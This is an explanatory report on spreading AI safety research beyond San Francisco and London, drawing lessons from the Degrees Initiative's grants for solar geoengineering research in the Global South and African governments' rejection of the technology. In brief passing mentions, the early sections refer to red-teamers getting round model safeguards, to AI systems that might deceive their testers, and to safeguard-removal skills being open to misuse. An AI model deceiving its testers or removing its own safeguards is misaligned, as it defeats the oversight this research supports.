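# Building AI safety research capacity outside the main technology hubs

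## Where AI safety research is done and what research capacity means

AI safety research is work to understand and reduce the harm that artificial intelligence systems cause or could cause. Technical researchers test AI models, study their inner workings and look for ways to train them to behave better. Governance researchers work on the laws, company policies and international agreements for building and using AI. Most full-time researchers live in or near a few cities, mainly the San Francisco Bay Area, London, Oxford and Washington, though people almost everywhere use the systems they study. Small groups have started elsewhere, including in Cape Town, Nairobi and Buenos Aires. It is still unclear whether more of these groups would make AI safer, and how much they would cost.

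### What the researchers do, and how many there are

Some AI safety research needs no experiments. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes a field that includes cataloguing the harms AI might do and arguing about whether advanced systems would come to pursue goals at odds with human ones. Experimental work often starts with evaluation. A team writes a set of questions or tasks, runs a model on them and records how often it produces, say, hate speech or instructions for making a dangerous chemical. In red-teaming, testers pose as malicious users and try to get round the model's safeguards. Interpretability researchers trace the computations inside the model that turn an input into an output, because good behaviour in a test is weak evidence about a system that might deceive its testers. Other researchers try to change the model, by filtering its training text or training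 it on human judgements of its answers. When an answer is too hard for a person to judge directly, they experiment with schemes such as debate, in which one AI system defends its answer against another's challenges and the person only has to decide which system won.

Nobody has a good count of the people working on AI safety. The most detailed attempt, from September 2025, went organisation by organisation and found about 1,100 full-time workers, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical work and 500 worked in governance, advocacy and similar areas. The count leaves out many academics who work on safety in ordinary computer science departments, and it probably includes too many people at some broad policy institutes. Its company figures are the least reliable. It lists 25 people at OpenAI, while a separate estimate by Olson (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*,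 as reported in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, puts the number at around 200. That estimate finds 373 safety workers among the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI combined. The total of 1,100 is therefore probably too low, and it is also old. Training fellowships alone expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, though not all of them will stay in the field.

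Publications give a better picture of geography, at least by country. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University finds authors from American organisations on 21% of the AI safety articles published between 2019 and 2024. China follows with 12%, Germany with 5%, and the United Kingdom and India with 4% each. India's output grew almost sixteenfold over the period. No African or Latin American country is in the top ten. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that these figures are estimates, because a machine-learning model identifies the articles. The model uses a very broad definition of safety, makes mistakes, and covers only work with an English title and abstract.

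There is much less data on cities. In one undated tally of the 80,000 Hours job board, which many people entering the field use, 61 of 112 openings in AI safety and policy were in San Francisco and 16 were in London. A map of local AI safety communities shows seven in all of Africa, fewer than in the Netherlands. AI safety research seems to be concentrated in fewer cities when it is defined more narrowly. Researchers around the world publish on making AI systems robust or fair, but the organisations that work only on AI safety are located near one another. These organisations also make up a shrinking share of the field. Of 954 safety papers accepted at two big machine-learning conferences in 2026, only 150 had a traceable link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder.

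### Why the work clusters

AI safety research is concentrated in San Francisco and London, most obviously because major AI companies are there. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, Google DeepMind is based in London, and their safety teams are among the largest employers in the field.

Mentors may matter more. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs the best-known training fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior people able to supervise beginners. Organisations that cannot spare time for supervision hire only people who need little of it. To judge this, they rely most on having worked with the candidate themselves or on a strong recommendation from a colleague who has. An equally able candidate in Lagos who has not worked with anyone they know is at a disadvantage, regardless of the quality of her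 papers.

The programs where people meet research colleagues are concentrated in a few cities. MATS placed its winter 2026 research streams in the Bay Area, London and Washington. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, which covers governance, requires three months in a London office. Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley, offers its visiting fellows contact with more than 100 researchers and pays for their travel and housing, but does not let them take part remotely. Funding is also concentrated. Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety, and one foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), probably supplies over half of the philanthropic funds. With so few people reading proposals, applicants who have met one of them must have an advantage.

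Money and computing power are fairly easy to provide to distant research groups. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, the company Lambda provided the graphics processors (the chips that run AI models) for a fellowship in Cape Town. Anyone with a connection and a budget can also query a commercial model, and anyone with enough hardware can download an open one and look inside it. This access supports a good deal of safety research, including interpretability, which is the largest branch at the main machine-learning conferences, with 657 of 2,328 safety papers since 2019. But it depends on the companies that develop the models. At Brookings' 2025 webinar *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety*, Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, a Kenyan research group, pointed out that these companies alone decide which parts of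 a model to release and to whom. She added that African researchers also face unreliable electricity and internet access, and a lack of funds.

Mentoring depends partly on location. OpenAI's *Safety Fellowship*, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, gives fellows a stipend, mentoring and computing support whether they work in Berkeley or from home, but no access to the company's internal systems. Moving to California therefore does not by itself give a researcher access to unreleased models, which generally requires a job at the company or a formal agreement with it. MATS Research found that only the companies themselves can study how to fit a safety measure into a commercial product without making the product worse at everything else. Researchers in a distant group cannot easily get to know people well enough to get a reference from them, and video calls are a poor substitute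 for working beside someone for six months.

One proposal from within the field is to open more hubs, which are shared offices for AI safety, in cities that already have many technical workers, such as Seattle, Austin, Atlanta or Montreal. A mid-career engineer with a family and a mortgage will not move to Berkeley, however worried she is about AI, but she might change jobs if there were a hub in her own city. New hubs might also reduce the groupthink that develops when everyone knows everyone. But the people able to set up a good hub have other valuable things to do, an office is hard to justify before there are people to fill it, and a new hub may draw people away from places where they would have learned more. A bolder version of the proposal would send experienced organisers abroad for three to six months, to cities such as Seoul or Jakarta, to start a hub with a local partner who would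 own it. One sceptic replied that the job depends mostly on local knowledge and networks, which a visitor lacks.

The North American version follows the supply of engineers. It would widen recruitment but do little for countries where people use AI and hardly anyone studies its effects.

### Individuals, institutions and national systems

Research capacity is the people, institutions, money, equipment and access needed to choose and answer research questions locally over a period of years. It exists at three levels. An individual has it when she can design a study, carry it out and defend the result. An institution has it when it can keep such people employed, give them supervisors and equipment, and continue a project after its founder leaves. A national system has it when there are several such institutions, public funding for them, universities that train new researchers, and officials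 who know which researchers to consult and can understand their findings.

Suppose a visiting team runs a one-week workshop in Accra and teaches twenty graduate students to test chatbots for dangerous medical advice in Twi, a language of Ghana. A year later, the health ministry wants to know whether a symptom-checking app is safe for Twi speakers. Three of the students have gone abroad, most of the others work in banks and software firms, and nobody has a post, a computing account or a supervisor for the study. The ministry does not know the workshop took place. The workshop produced individual skill for a while, but no capacity at the other two levels.

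Capacity is hardest to build at the middle level, the institution, because mentors are scarce and an institution without senior staff cannot turn trained beginners into researchers who train others. At the national level, much of the world is starting with little capacity. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI in only 26.8% of the African states for which it had measurements, and no dedicated AI safety institute anywhere on the continent.

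### The dispute over scope

How much AI safety research capacity a place lacks depends on what counts as AI safety research, and researchers disagree about that. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish two views. On what they call the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety is about very large disasters, up to human extinction, caused by future systems. On the Safety Conception, which they defend, the field covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including harm from biased hiring software and AI-assisted bioterrorism.

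The case for the narrow view rests mainly on the stakes, because extinction is final. The physicist Max Tegmark, asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, said that once humanity is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, has called machines that overtake human intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) cites both remarks but rejects the argument. A second, practical argument is that a small field that takes on every harm may leave few people working on the one it began with. When Semafor reported in April 2024 that the meaning of AI safety was widening, it noted complaints from some in the field and praise from others.

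Those who want the wider scope point first to present harms. Okolo (2025), introducing a set of commentaries for the Brookings Institution in Washington in *A new writing series*, argues that the dominant discussion favours abstract future scenarios over harms that marginalised communities suffer now. Governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America are buying systems that companies designed for other conditions, and standard tests of those systems rely on American law, history and culture. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) objects that the new government AI safety bodies have no mandate to examine systems already in use. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the boundary of a field determines whom officials treat as experts, so a narrow boundary excludes people who study present harms from policy discussions.

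The Brookings contributors differ on what AI safety covers. For Ben Kereopa-Yorke, who wrote about Oceania, it means controlling present damage, including the water and power that data centres consume. Maia Levy Daniel said that Latin America has no settled definition and that Spanish has no perfect translation of the term. Chege's definition includes current risks that could grow as systems improve. Jam Kraprayoon and his co-author focused on a danger listed among the catastrophic risks, that advanced AI could aid cyberattacks, and argued that Southeast Asia matters because criminal scam centres already operate there on a huge scale. Segun and colleagues cover both immediate and catastrophic risks. The disagreement over which risks to prioritise is therefore not one between rich countries and poor ones.

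Silva studied a sample of 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and reports that direct harms to society come up in 78% of the papers on ethics but in only 11% of those on safety. Part of that gap comes from the method. The classifier had to put each paper in a single category, and its instructions defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups and safety as research on highly capable systems. A paper about discrimination would therefore nearly always be classified as ethics. The same objection applies to the finding that only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mention race, though that number is still strikingly small.

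A wider definition of AI safety would not move the research to new places. *Whose fairness?* (2026) maps the literature on AI bias, the present harm that researchers have studied longest, and finds that the United States accounts for 48.7% of first-authored papers. Some practical work is relevant under both the wider and narrower definitions. For example, if a tester finds that a model's safeguards fail in Khmer, that finding is useful to people worried about hate speech and to people worried about malware.

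### Three claims and two worries

Advocates of spreading AI safety research more widely tend to make several arguments at once, and a distinction from environmental policy helps to separate them. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), David Cash, William Clark and colleagues asked why only some scientific advice changes what decision-makers do. They concluded that advice needs to be credible, salient and legitimate. It is credible if the evidence and reasoning are technically sound, salient if it bears on a decision that someone has to make, and legitimate if those it affects see the process as fair, unbiased and respectful of their values. Improving one of these qualities can weaken another. For example, bringing more parties into a study may make it more legitimate but slow it down, so that it arrives after the decision.

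The claim that distributing safety research more widely improves risk assessment is mostly about credibility. If it is right, researchers outside the hub cities should find dangers that teams there miss, using methods those teams would accept. Kraprayoon makes a testable version of the claim, that evaluations of cyber risk would be more accurate if they drew on people who know how Southeast Asian scam operations work.

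The claim about legitimacy could hold even if the new researchers found nothing new. Segun and colleagues argue that outside powers have repeatedly overridden African sovereignty, and that AI rules written without Africans would continue the pattern. Evidence for the claim would need to show that governments and the public accept findings more readily when their own researchers took part, and an invitation to a conference is not enough to show that.

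Policy uptake, meaning officials' use of research in a decision, depends first on salience. Levy Daniel described Latin American bills that require risk evaluations without specifying how to carry them out, a gap a local researcher could fill. The MATS Research interviews, which give the hub's perspective, also indicate that local presence matters, because knowledge of how a government works is largely tacit and people pick it up by working in or near one. A laboratory in Berkeley could run a flawless test of a model in Hausa and still have no effect in Abuja if no official there had asked for it or knew the researchers.

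There are two worries about these claims. The first is that building capacity outside the hubs takes up senior researchers' time, which is the scarcest input. A stipend may go further outside the hubs, but an hour spent mentoring in Nairobi can't be spent in London. The right way to judge this work is to compare it with what the same mentors and money would otherwise have achieved.

The other is capability diffusion, the spread of the knowledge, people or tools needed to build or misuse powerful AI. Someone who learns to remove a model's safeguards for testing could also use that skill for misuse. This risk exists in Berkeley too, and it varies with the subject. A course on drafting regulation carries little risk, while a course on testing whether models can help with weapons carries much more.

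## The Degrees Initiative and solar geoengineering research

The Degrees Initiative, a small British charity, has spent about fifteen years on a problem much like the one in AI safety. A few institutions in rich countries dominated the early research on solar geoengineering, which would affect every country if anyone used it. Degrees pays scientists in low- and middle-income countries to study what geoengineering would do where they live. Its first grants date from 2018, so it has a record, which its critics have examined closely.

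Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification (SRM), means cooling the planet by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. In the most studied version, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would spread reflective particles such as sulphates high in the atmosphere, imitating the cooling that follows a large volcanic eruption. The greenhouse gases would remain in the atmosphere, so aircraft would have to keep replenishing the particles. The Salata Institute (2024) at Harvard warns that stopping could cause a "termination shock" of rapid warming. The institute also considers the international rules inadequate. The Paris Agreement does not address the technology, and a 2010 moratorium under the Convention on Biological Diversity is not binding and exempts small-scale research.

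The effects would differ by region because dimming the sun does not exactly reverse what greenhouse gases do. It can bring the average temperature back down without restoring where and when rain used to fall, since rainfall also depends on winds, monsoons and evaporation. In *Southeast Asia's Extreme Precipitation Response to Solar Radiation Management with GLENS Simulations*, a Degrees-funded team from Indonesia found that simulated solar radiation management often makes Indonesia wetter, with fewer dry spells, while Vietnam, Thailand, Cambodia and the Philippines get longer dry periods. Indonesia and Vietnam could therefore have opposite interests under the same global average temperature.

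### From workshops to grants

Degrees began in March 2010 as the SRM Governance Initiative, which the Royal Society in London set up with the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, and TWAS, an academy of sciences for developing countries. According to the Degrees Initiative's *Our values and history*, a working group of 28 academics and NGO representatives from 16 countries was meant to recommend how to govern SRM. The project decided that recommendations would be premature, so its 2011 report set out possibilities instead.

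The organisers then held meetings with climate scientists in India, Pakistan and China, and three more in Africa. A 2015 grant from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) paid for many more workshops. Participants said they wanted local scientists to study the local effects, but pointed out that nobody would fund the work.

Andy Parker, who has led the project since 2011, came to the same conclusion. "You do not build capacity through engagement workshops", Parker wrote in *The Global South Has SRM Experts* (2025). He argued that expertise in SRM, in rich and poor countries alike, had come mostly from years of doing research. Parker is not a neutral judge of his own programme, but his reasoning is sound.

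A second Open Philanthropy grant, in 2017, allowed the project to pay for research. The Degrees Modelling Fund, as it is now called, opened in 2018 with eight teams, in Argentina, Bangladesh, Benin, Indonesia, Iran, Ivory Coast, Jamaica and South Africa. TWAS ran it at first. In 2021 the project became an independent charity and took its present name.

### What a grant involves

Degrees publishes an open call, outside scientists review the proposals, and a grants committee separate from the staff chooses the teams. Recipients must be citizens of an eligible country and live in one. The 2023 call, which fundsforNGOs reposted, barred established SRM experts from the Global North from joining an applicant's team. Applicants need little knowledge of SRM, but they must already be competent in the kind of analysis they propose, such as modelling river flow or the spread of malaria.

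Degrees brings working climate scientists into solar geoengineering research, which is far easier and quicker than training beginners. A similar scheme for AI safety would recruit linguists, security researchers and statisticians who already have university posts. It would probably produce research sooner than a course for undergraduates, but it would work badly in a country with few such people.

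The grants cover salaries, computing, publication fees and conference travel. A first grant is worth up to £55,000, or about $75,000. According to the Degrees Initiative's *Resources for DMF applicants* (2026), two members of each team usually attend a planning workshop, where they present their research plan for criticism, and the teams then stay in touch through monthly calls. Degrees also assigns each team two research collaborators, experienced SRM modellers who explain the peculiarities of SRM simulations and help the team obtain data. Teams don't have to use their help, but Degrees reports that most count the collaborators among the best parts of the scheme. Applications must be in English because the charity cannot yet support teams that do not speak it well.

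The collaborators are unpaid volunteers, which is how Degrees avoids the shortage of mentors that AI safety organisations complain of. It also means that the charity's accounts understate what the programme costs. Five of the collaborators are scientists from the Global South who began working on SRM with a Degrees grant, so the supply is growing. Degrees also gave existing teams a role in its 2025 call. Applicants had to come from places where it had no active project, and the leader or co-leader of an existing team had to sponsor them and join the application, according to the Degrees Initiative's *DMF* call.

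The modelling fund did not cover politics and ethics, such as who would decide to use SRM and who would compensate people harmed by it. A separate Socio-Political Fund, announced in 2023, offers $45,000 to a team or $25,000 to a single researcher, according to the Degrees Initiative's *Degrees launches world's first research fund for SRM social science*. The first nine teams started in 2024. One, in Ghana, is working on national guidance for governing SRM, and another is comparing beliefs about it in Brazil, India and South Africa.

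A £55,000 grant does not keep a research group going for long. In 2026 Degrees offered four of its established teams up to £200,000 each over 30 months, in a competition closed to newcomers. The Degrees Initiative's *Expansion Grants* page gives two reasons: team leaders need more time for the research, and young scientists need more stable careers. Both are institutional problems that eight years of small grants had not solved.

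The most ambitious attempt to build an institution is in Africa. In early 2024 a team at the University of Cape Town won Rockefeller Foundation funding to explore an African research coalition, and a year later Parker described plans for a hub as well advanced. The Africa Climate Intervention Research Hub met in Cape Town in May 2025 and had its own website by December, according to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (December'2025)*. The main measure of its success will be whether it can employ people and choose projects without Degrees.

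### A river basin in Malaysia

Between December 2021 and early 2022, floods in Malaysia killed more than 50 people and caused losses of nearly $1.5 billion. Mou Leong Tan, a scientist at Universiti Sains Malaysia, wanted to know whether SRM would make such floods less likely and how it would affect droughts. According to the Degrees Initiative's *Impact of SRM on Hydro-climatic Extremes in Malaysia*, his 2023 grant supported a team, including four early-career scientists, from two Malaysian universities. They chose the Muda River basin, a farming area that supplies water to the country's northern states.

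For *Assessment of solar geoengineering impact on precipitation and temperature extremes*, Tan, Tew, Liew and colleagues (2024) used existing simulations from four climate models in the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project (GeoMIP), in which research centres run the same experiments so that the results can be compared. They used four scenarios for the century: very high emissions, moderate emissions, and two in which solar geoengineering brings the warming from very high emissions down to roughly the moderate level. One of the geoengineering scenarios involves dimming the sun, and the other involves injecting sulphate particles. The researchers corrected the simulated rainfall and temperatures for bias, averaged the four models, and calculated measures of extreme weather such as the number of consecutive dry days.

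Without SRM, the basin warmed by 3.5°C by the end of the century under very high emissions. With either form of SRM, it warmed by 2°C, and the extreme rain that causes floods stayed close to its level under moderate emissions. But the sulphate version brought less rain from January to May and longer dry spells between 2045 and 2084. January to May is already the dry season, so farmers could lose water when they have the least.

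In *Integrating a comprehensive index and the SWAT+ model to assess drought characteristics*, the same team later combined rainfall, river levels and soil moisture into a single drought index. In the simulations, dimming the sun reduced the risk of drought in Malaysia, while sulphate injection caused severe dry spells like those under high emissions. The difference matters because nobody has a practical way to dim the sun directly, and sulphates are the leading proposal.

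The results are different again for the Kelantan, another Malaysian river. *Impacts of Solar Radiation Management on Hydro-Climatic Extremes in Southeast Asia* used an older set of simulations and found that SRM lowered the river's flood peaks but also left less water in the dry season. *Tropical Hydro-climatic Responses to Global Warming and Solar Radiation Modification* used the GeoMIP simulations and projected heavier rain from November to January and a greater risk of floods in the middle of the century. These differences are a reason to be cautious about any single result, including the one for the Muda.

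Still, this is fair evidence that spreading research more widely improves the assessment of risk. Scientists in Colorado or London could have analysed the same simulations, but it took people who knew the basin to ask about its dry season, and they found a danger that a regional average might well have hidden.

### Counting the results

Nearly all the figures on Degrees' growth come from the charity itself. The Degrees Initiative's *Annual Report and Financial Statements 2024* (2026) lists more than 170 researchers, 37 projects and 22 countries, with over 30 published papers. A year later, in December 2025, the charity's *2025 in review* (2025) put the number of papers at 60, half of them from that year. The latest totals, in the charity's *Grants*, are 259 researchers, 42 projects and 27 countries, with more than $5 million awarded. That page is undated, but it must be later than the 2025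 grants, which went to teams in five new countries. The grants average about $19,000 per researcher, excluding the charity's other costs.

In August 2025, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) named fourteen people who have held Degrees grants to help write its next assessment. They are also established scientists in other subjects, and the panel may have picked them for that work. Some researchers also seem able to manage without Degrees. Romaric Odoulami, a Beninese scientist at the University of Cape Town, won about $1.5 million from the Simons Foundation, an American funder of science, to study alternative materials for reflecting sunlight. Four team leaders joined the steering group of an international research programme on climate intervention.

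The number of researchers "supported" is less informative, because it includes everyone who has been on a team. The number still working on SRM would be more useful. Of the eight teams funded in 2018, six received further grants in 2021, and three had stopped work by August 2024.

### The critics' evidence

That last figure comes from Anja Chalmin, a researcher with the ETC Group and its ally Geoengineering Monitor, which campaigns against geoengineering. In *Global Southwashing*, Chalmin (2024) accused Degrees of imposing its own agenda on climate research in poorer countries. She argues that the grants make solar geoengineering look normal and prepare the way for outdoor experiments. Degrees seems never to have answered her point by point, so its defence has to come from its rules, its accounts and what its leader and grantees have written.

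Chalmin examined 28 peer-reviewed papers that Degrees-funded teams had published by the end of August 2024. About 80% had at least one author at an institution in the Global North, and more than half had at least two. Northern authors were in the majority on three papers. At least eight authors had links to Harvard's solar geoengineering programme, which cancelled a planned outdoor experiment in March 2024.

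The figures look right, but they are weak evidence of control. Degrees gives every team two experienced collaborators, most of whom work in rich countries, and people who help with a study usually become co-authors. The collaborators join after the team has written its proposal and won the grant. The Muda paper appears to be among Chalmin's 80%. It has seven authors, five working in Malaysia, one in India and one in the United States, and the Malaysian team had picked the river before Degrees assigned anyone to help. Chalmin has a better case about the early years, when half of the first Bangladeshi team worked at Northern institutions. A fall in Northern co-authorship as teams gain experience would be good evidence of growing independence, but nobody seems to have repeated her count.

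Her evidence on emissions is stronger. Of the 26 studies that used standard climate scenarios, 17 considered only high or very high emissions. Two compared these with intermediate emissions, seven considered only intermediate emissions, and none considered low emissions. The most common scenario, RCP8.5, assumes no effort to cut emissions, and many researchers doubt it will happen. The hotter the world is without SRM, the more useful SRM will seem. Only 11 of the 19 papers with a high-emission scenario named it in the abstract, which is the part a busy official is most likely to read.

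An extreme scenario is scientifically useful because it produces a large effect, which is easier to tell apart from ordinary variation in the weather. Degrees' Iranian team gave this reason in its 2024 paper, as Chalmin acknowledges, and admitted that the scenario was "inconsistent with present-day projections of mitigation attempts".

Another reason is that the teams mostly work with simulations that already exist. The GeoMIP experiments in the Muda study start from very high emissions by design, and the older set used in the Kelantan and Indonesian studies starts from RCP8.5. The modelling centres had already chosen the scenarios, so Degrees did not need to tell anyone which to use. Researchers can choose their own questions and still depend on other people's assumptions, as an AI safety group in Nairobi would if it relied on a benchmark written in California.

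Assuming high emissions did not guarantee results that favoured geoengineering, as the dry seasons in Malaysia show. But Degrees could easily require its teams to state the scenario in every abstract, and it could pay for work on milder scenarios. Chalmin's *Geoengineering the stratosphere* (2026) repeated the charge against newer papers. Degrees is also helping to turn global simulations into detailed regional data that anyone can use, as described in *A Year of Growth, Dialogue, and Collective Learning* by the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering (DSG), an American non-profit. These data should help address Chalmin's further complaint that Northern models neglect local conditions, but they will not fix the use of unlikely scenarios.

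### Who sets the agenda

Degrees promises its teams full academic freedom, but Chalmin doubts this because 26 of the 28 papers modelled stratospheric aerosols and nearly all followed the same pattern, moving from temperature and rainfall to crops, floods or disease. She also quotes Laurence Delina, a climate expert in Hong Kong, who said there was little or no money for social scientists who wanted to take part. Citing a private communication that is hard to check, she reports that almost all of the roughly 40 researchers at a 2023 workshop in Mexico City were more interested in other climate problems.

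Applicants' freedom to choose what they study seems real but narrow. They may study techniques other than aerosols, such as brightening clouds over the sea, and reviewers do not mark them down for it. But Degrees tells undecided applicants that aerosols may be the better choice, because more is known about them and most of the other teams study them. The social science fund partly addresses Delina's criticism, though its grants are smaller and it started five years after the modelling fund. A hydrologist in Mali who thinks irrigation matters more than SRM still cannot get a grant to work on irrigation instead. Any funder with a single subject has this problem, including AI safety funders who offer money for work on catastrophic risks to people who are more worried about fraud or biased software.

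Chalmin is also largely right about who runs the organisation. In 2024 she found that all its staff, most of its trustees and more than two-thirds of its volunteers were based in the Global North. Degrees says that its board has a balance of Northern and Southern voices, but the existing trustees appoint the new ones, so grantees cannot change the board's membership. Her claim that the staff choose which teams to fund is less well supported, since Degrees leaves that to the independent committee. But volunteers have reviewed applications, and a committee can be independent of the staff while sharing the outlook of a small, mostly Northern field. Other organisations have been more open about the imbalance. Sipra and Talati (2026), in *Colonialism, SRM, and Contending with DSG's Privilege*, wrote that the power to set agendas and hand out money is slanted towards the North, and that their own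 organisation benefits.

Open Philanthropy, whose main backers are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, has given Degrees more than $8 million since 2015. It supplied 59% of the charity's income in 2024 (£1.52 million of £2.57 million), according to the accounts. Chalmin points out that several of the funders also pay for groups that plan outdoor experiments. Degrees publishes its donors' names, and there is no evidence that any of them has interfered with a study. Their influence is more general, in that wealthy foundations decided that this subject deserved money when others did not. *Solar geoengineering research in the global public interest* calls privately funded research insufficient for the decisions ahead and proposes an international network of research centres.

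Degrees describes itself as impartial on whether anyone should ever use SRM, but its annual report also gives critics some support. The trustees list public mistrust of SRM research as a risk that could reduce the charity's income, and they plan to respond with "risk-risk and Global South and climate justice messaging". A risk-risk argument compares the dangers of using SRM with the dangers of not using it. The comparison is sensible, but Chalmin criticises supporters for promoting this framing because it tends to leave out political and ecological dangers. An impartial organisation should be careful about using it to protect its income.

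Open Philanthropy made its last grant to Degrees in 2024. Degrees found seven new funders that year and ended it with £3.5 million in reserves, so it was not in immediate trouble. But it had relied heavily on Open Philanthropy for nearly a decade, and AI safety groups outside the hub cities may well depend on the same foundation.

### Cape Town, May 2025

The argument became public when Degrees held a conference on SRM in Cape Town from 12 to 16 May 2025. With 300 people from 49 countries, it was the largest SRM conference at the time. The Hands Off Mother Earth (HOME) Alliance, an activist group, called the research "neo-colonial experimentation" in a press release headed "Africa is Not A Laboratory".

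Thirty African scientists replied on 13 May in the Africa Climate Intervention Research Hub's *Informed voices, informed futures* (2025). They wanted to know how SRM would affect Africa if others used it, since the effects would reach the continent whatever Africans decided, and wrote that they were not calling for its use. They argued that excluding African scientists from the research "would be far more colonial" than including them.

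The statement deserves considerable weight on the question of who is using whom. Its signatories are senior enough to speak for themselves, and several work in government, at Ghana's Environmental Protection Authority, Uganda's water and environment ministry and Kenya's meteorological department. But most have ties to Degrees, which published the statement on its website, and they wrote it in response to the press release. It does not cover emission scenarios, co-authors or trustees.

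Some of the critics are African. In 2023 Chukwumerije Okereke made a similar case against SRM research in the *New York Times*, in "My Continent Is Not Your Giant Climate Laboratory". Eighteen African scientists also replied to that piece, and Geoengineering News (2023) circulated their reply in *DMF scientists respond to NYT opinion piece on SRM*. Local research has given Africans more say in the debate, but they still disagree, and African governments have collectively rejected solar geoengineering. Anyone who expects local AI safety researchers to make a policy acceptable to the public should expect similar divisions.

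The conference also showed how little of the research had reached officials. A day before it opened, researchers met policymakers from five Latin American countries. Ted Parson of the University of California, Los Angeles, whose institute organised the session, wrote in Legal Planet's *A Landmark Geoengineering Conversation in the Global South* that SRM was new to the officials. Several were alarmed that something so important to their countries had advanced so far without their knowledge. Parson is a Degrees collaborator and praises the event warmly, which makes this admission more credible. Degrees had been funding research in Latin America for seven years by then, but it hired its first policy staff only in late 2024. It has since held workshops for policymakers in Nairobi and Bogotá, and Ghana's foreign minister has praised its work, though no government is yet known to have changed a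 decision because of that work.

Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of Degrees. Auditors have checked its financial statements, but not whether the grants worked. An evaluator would need to estimate what the scientists would have done without the money, because most were already publishing on climate and would presumably have continued. Degrees must know which applicants to its open calls narrowly missed a grant, so an evaluator could compare them with those who narrowly won one, looking at their later careers, publications and contacts with officials.

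## African governments' rejection of solar geoengineering

African governments turned more firmly against solar geoengineering in the same years that African scientists began to study it. Degrees paid its first African teams in 2018. In 2023 the continent's environment ministers called for a worldwide arrangement to prevent the use of SRM, and in July 2025, two months after the Cape Town conference, they rejected the technology outright. The rejection alone is not enough to conclude that the research had no influence on policy, because an official can read a study carefully and still oppose the technology it examines.

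### One paragraph in Addis Ababa

The African Ministerial Conference on the Environment (AMCEN), founded in 1985, agrees the positions that African diplomats take into international talks. In August 2023, the ministers met in Addis Ababa and adopted a long decision on climate change, much of it about finance. In paragraph 15, printed in AMCEN's *Report of the meeting of the nineteenth session* (2023), they expressed concern about the promotion of solar radiation management (SRM) and called for "a global governance mechanism for non-use of solar radiation management". They gave no reasons in that paragraph. Two paragraphs earlier, they had explained that they were cautious about removing carbon dioxide from the air because information about the risks was limited.

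In the same decision, the governments still stressed the importance of science for climate policy and promised to work with the IPCC on gaps in the evidence about Africa. Antia and Solanki, two campaigners who welcomed the decision's paragraph on solar geoengineering, wrote that it was not yet a unanimous African position.

### The failed resolution of 2024

Six months later that paragraph became the basis of the African position at the UN Environment Assembly, a meeting of governments in Nairobi that sets the UN's environmental agenda. Switzerland had proposed an expert group to review existing knowledge of SRM, including its ethics, risks and possible benefits. Guinea and Senegal, which were among the original sponsors, withdrew their support during the preparatory talks, according to the Third World Network, a campaigning research organisation.

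In *Countries failed to agree first steps on solar geoengineering at the UN*, McLaren and Corry (2024), two academics who watched the negotiations, describe a dispute over what counts as knowledge. The United States, supported by Saudi Arabia and Japan, wanted a strictly scientific process under the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and called anything on governance or geopolitics premature. The African Group, led by Djibouti, wanted a review limited to risks, but covering ethics, human rights and security as well as climate. It also wanted the text to mention the ministers' call for non-use. The European Union's position was somewhere between the two.

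The African diplomats supported a repository instead of the expert group. It would be a public collection of existing material to which governments could contribute. They drafted text asking the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to set out options for one, according to DSG's *A Controversial SRM Resolution Was Withdrawn at UNEA-6*. The talks collapsed over a compromise along these lines that gave the WMO a role and covered "activities" on SRM. The African Group feared that this would legitimise new experiments, while the United States objected to collecting governments' views before the scientific information was ready. Switzerland withdrew the proposal on 29 February 2024.

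Brazil had asked early on for money to build research capacity in developing countries, several of which supported the idea. In a second article, *The global conversation about solar geoengineering just changed* (2024), the two observers, McLaren and Corry, report that the African Group later opposed it, as did the United States for different reasons. They do not spell out the African Group's reasons, but they report that it wanted to avoid legitimizing new research. African governments were therefore arguing as a bloc against public funding for roughly the kind of work that Degrees was paying African scientists to do.

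### From non-use to rejection

The ministers went further in July 2025, when they met in Nairobi. Libya was the host, so their main text is called the Tripoli Declaration. In it they declared their "unequivocal rejection of stratospheric aerosol injection and other forms of solar geoengineering", citing environmental, ethical and geopolitical risks. In a separate decision they called for "the establishment of a solar geoengineering non-use agreement" and for a UN General Assembly resolution to support it. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Statements of Public Agencies* reproduces both texts.

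The ministers were partly replying to UNEP, whose executive director had invited governments to consider a resolution that would cover "stratospheric protection". They answered that they rejected any attempt to promote SRM. Josh Horton of the University of Chicago, whose reaction appears in SRM360's *African Ministers Reject SRM*, thinks they were preparing for another fight at the next Environment Assembly. The General Assembly suits them better than the Environment Assembly's meeting in Nairobi did, because developing countries hold a majority of the General Assembly's votes. The Environment Assembly works by consensus, so one powerful country can block a proposal.

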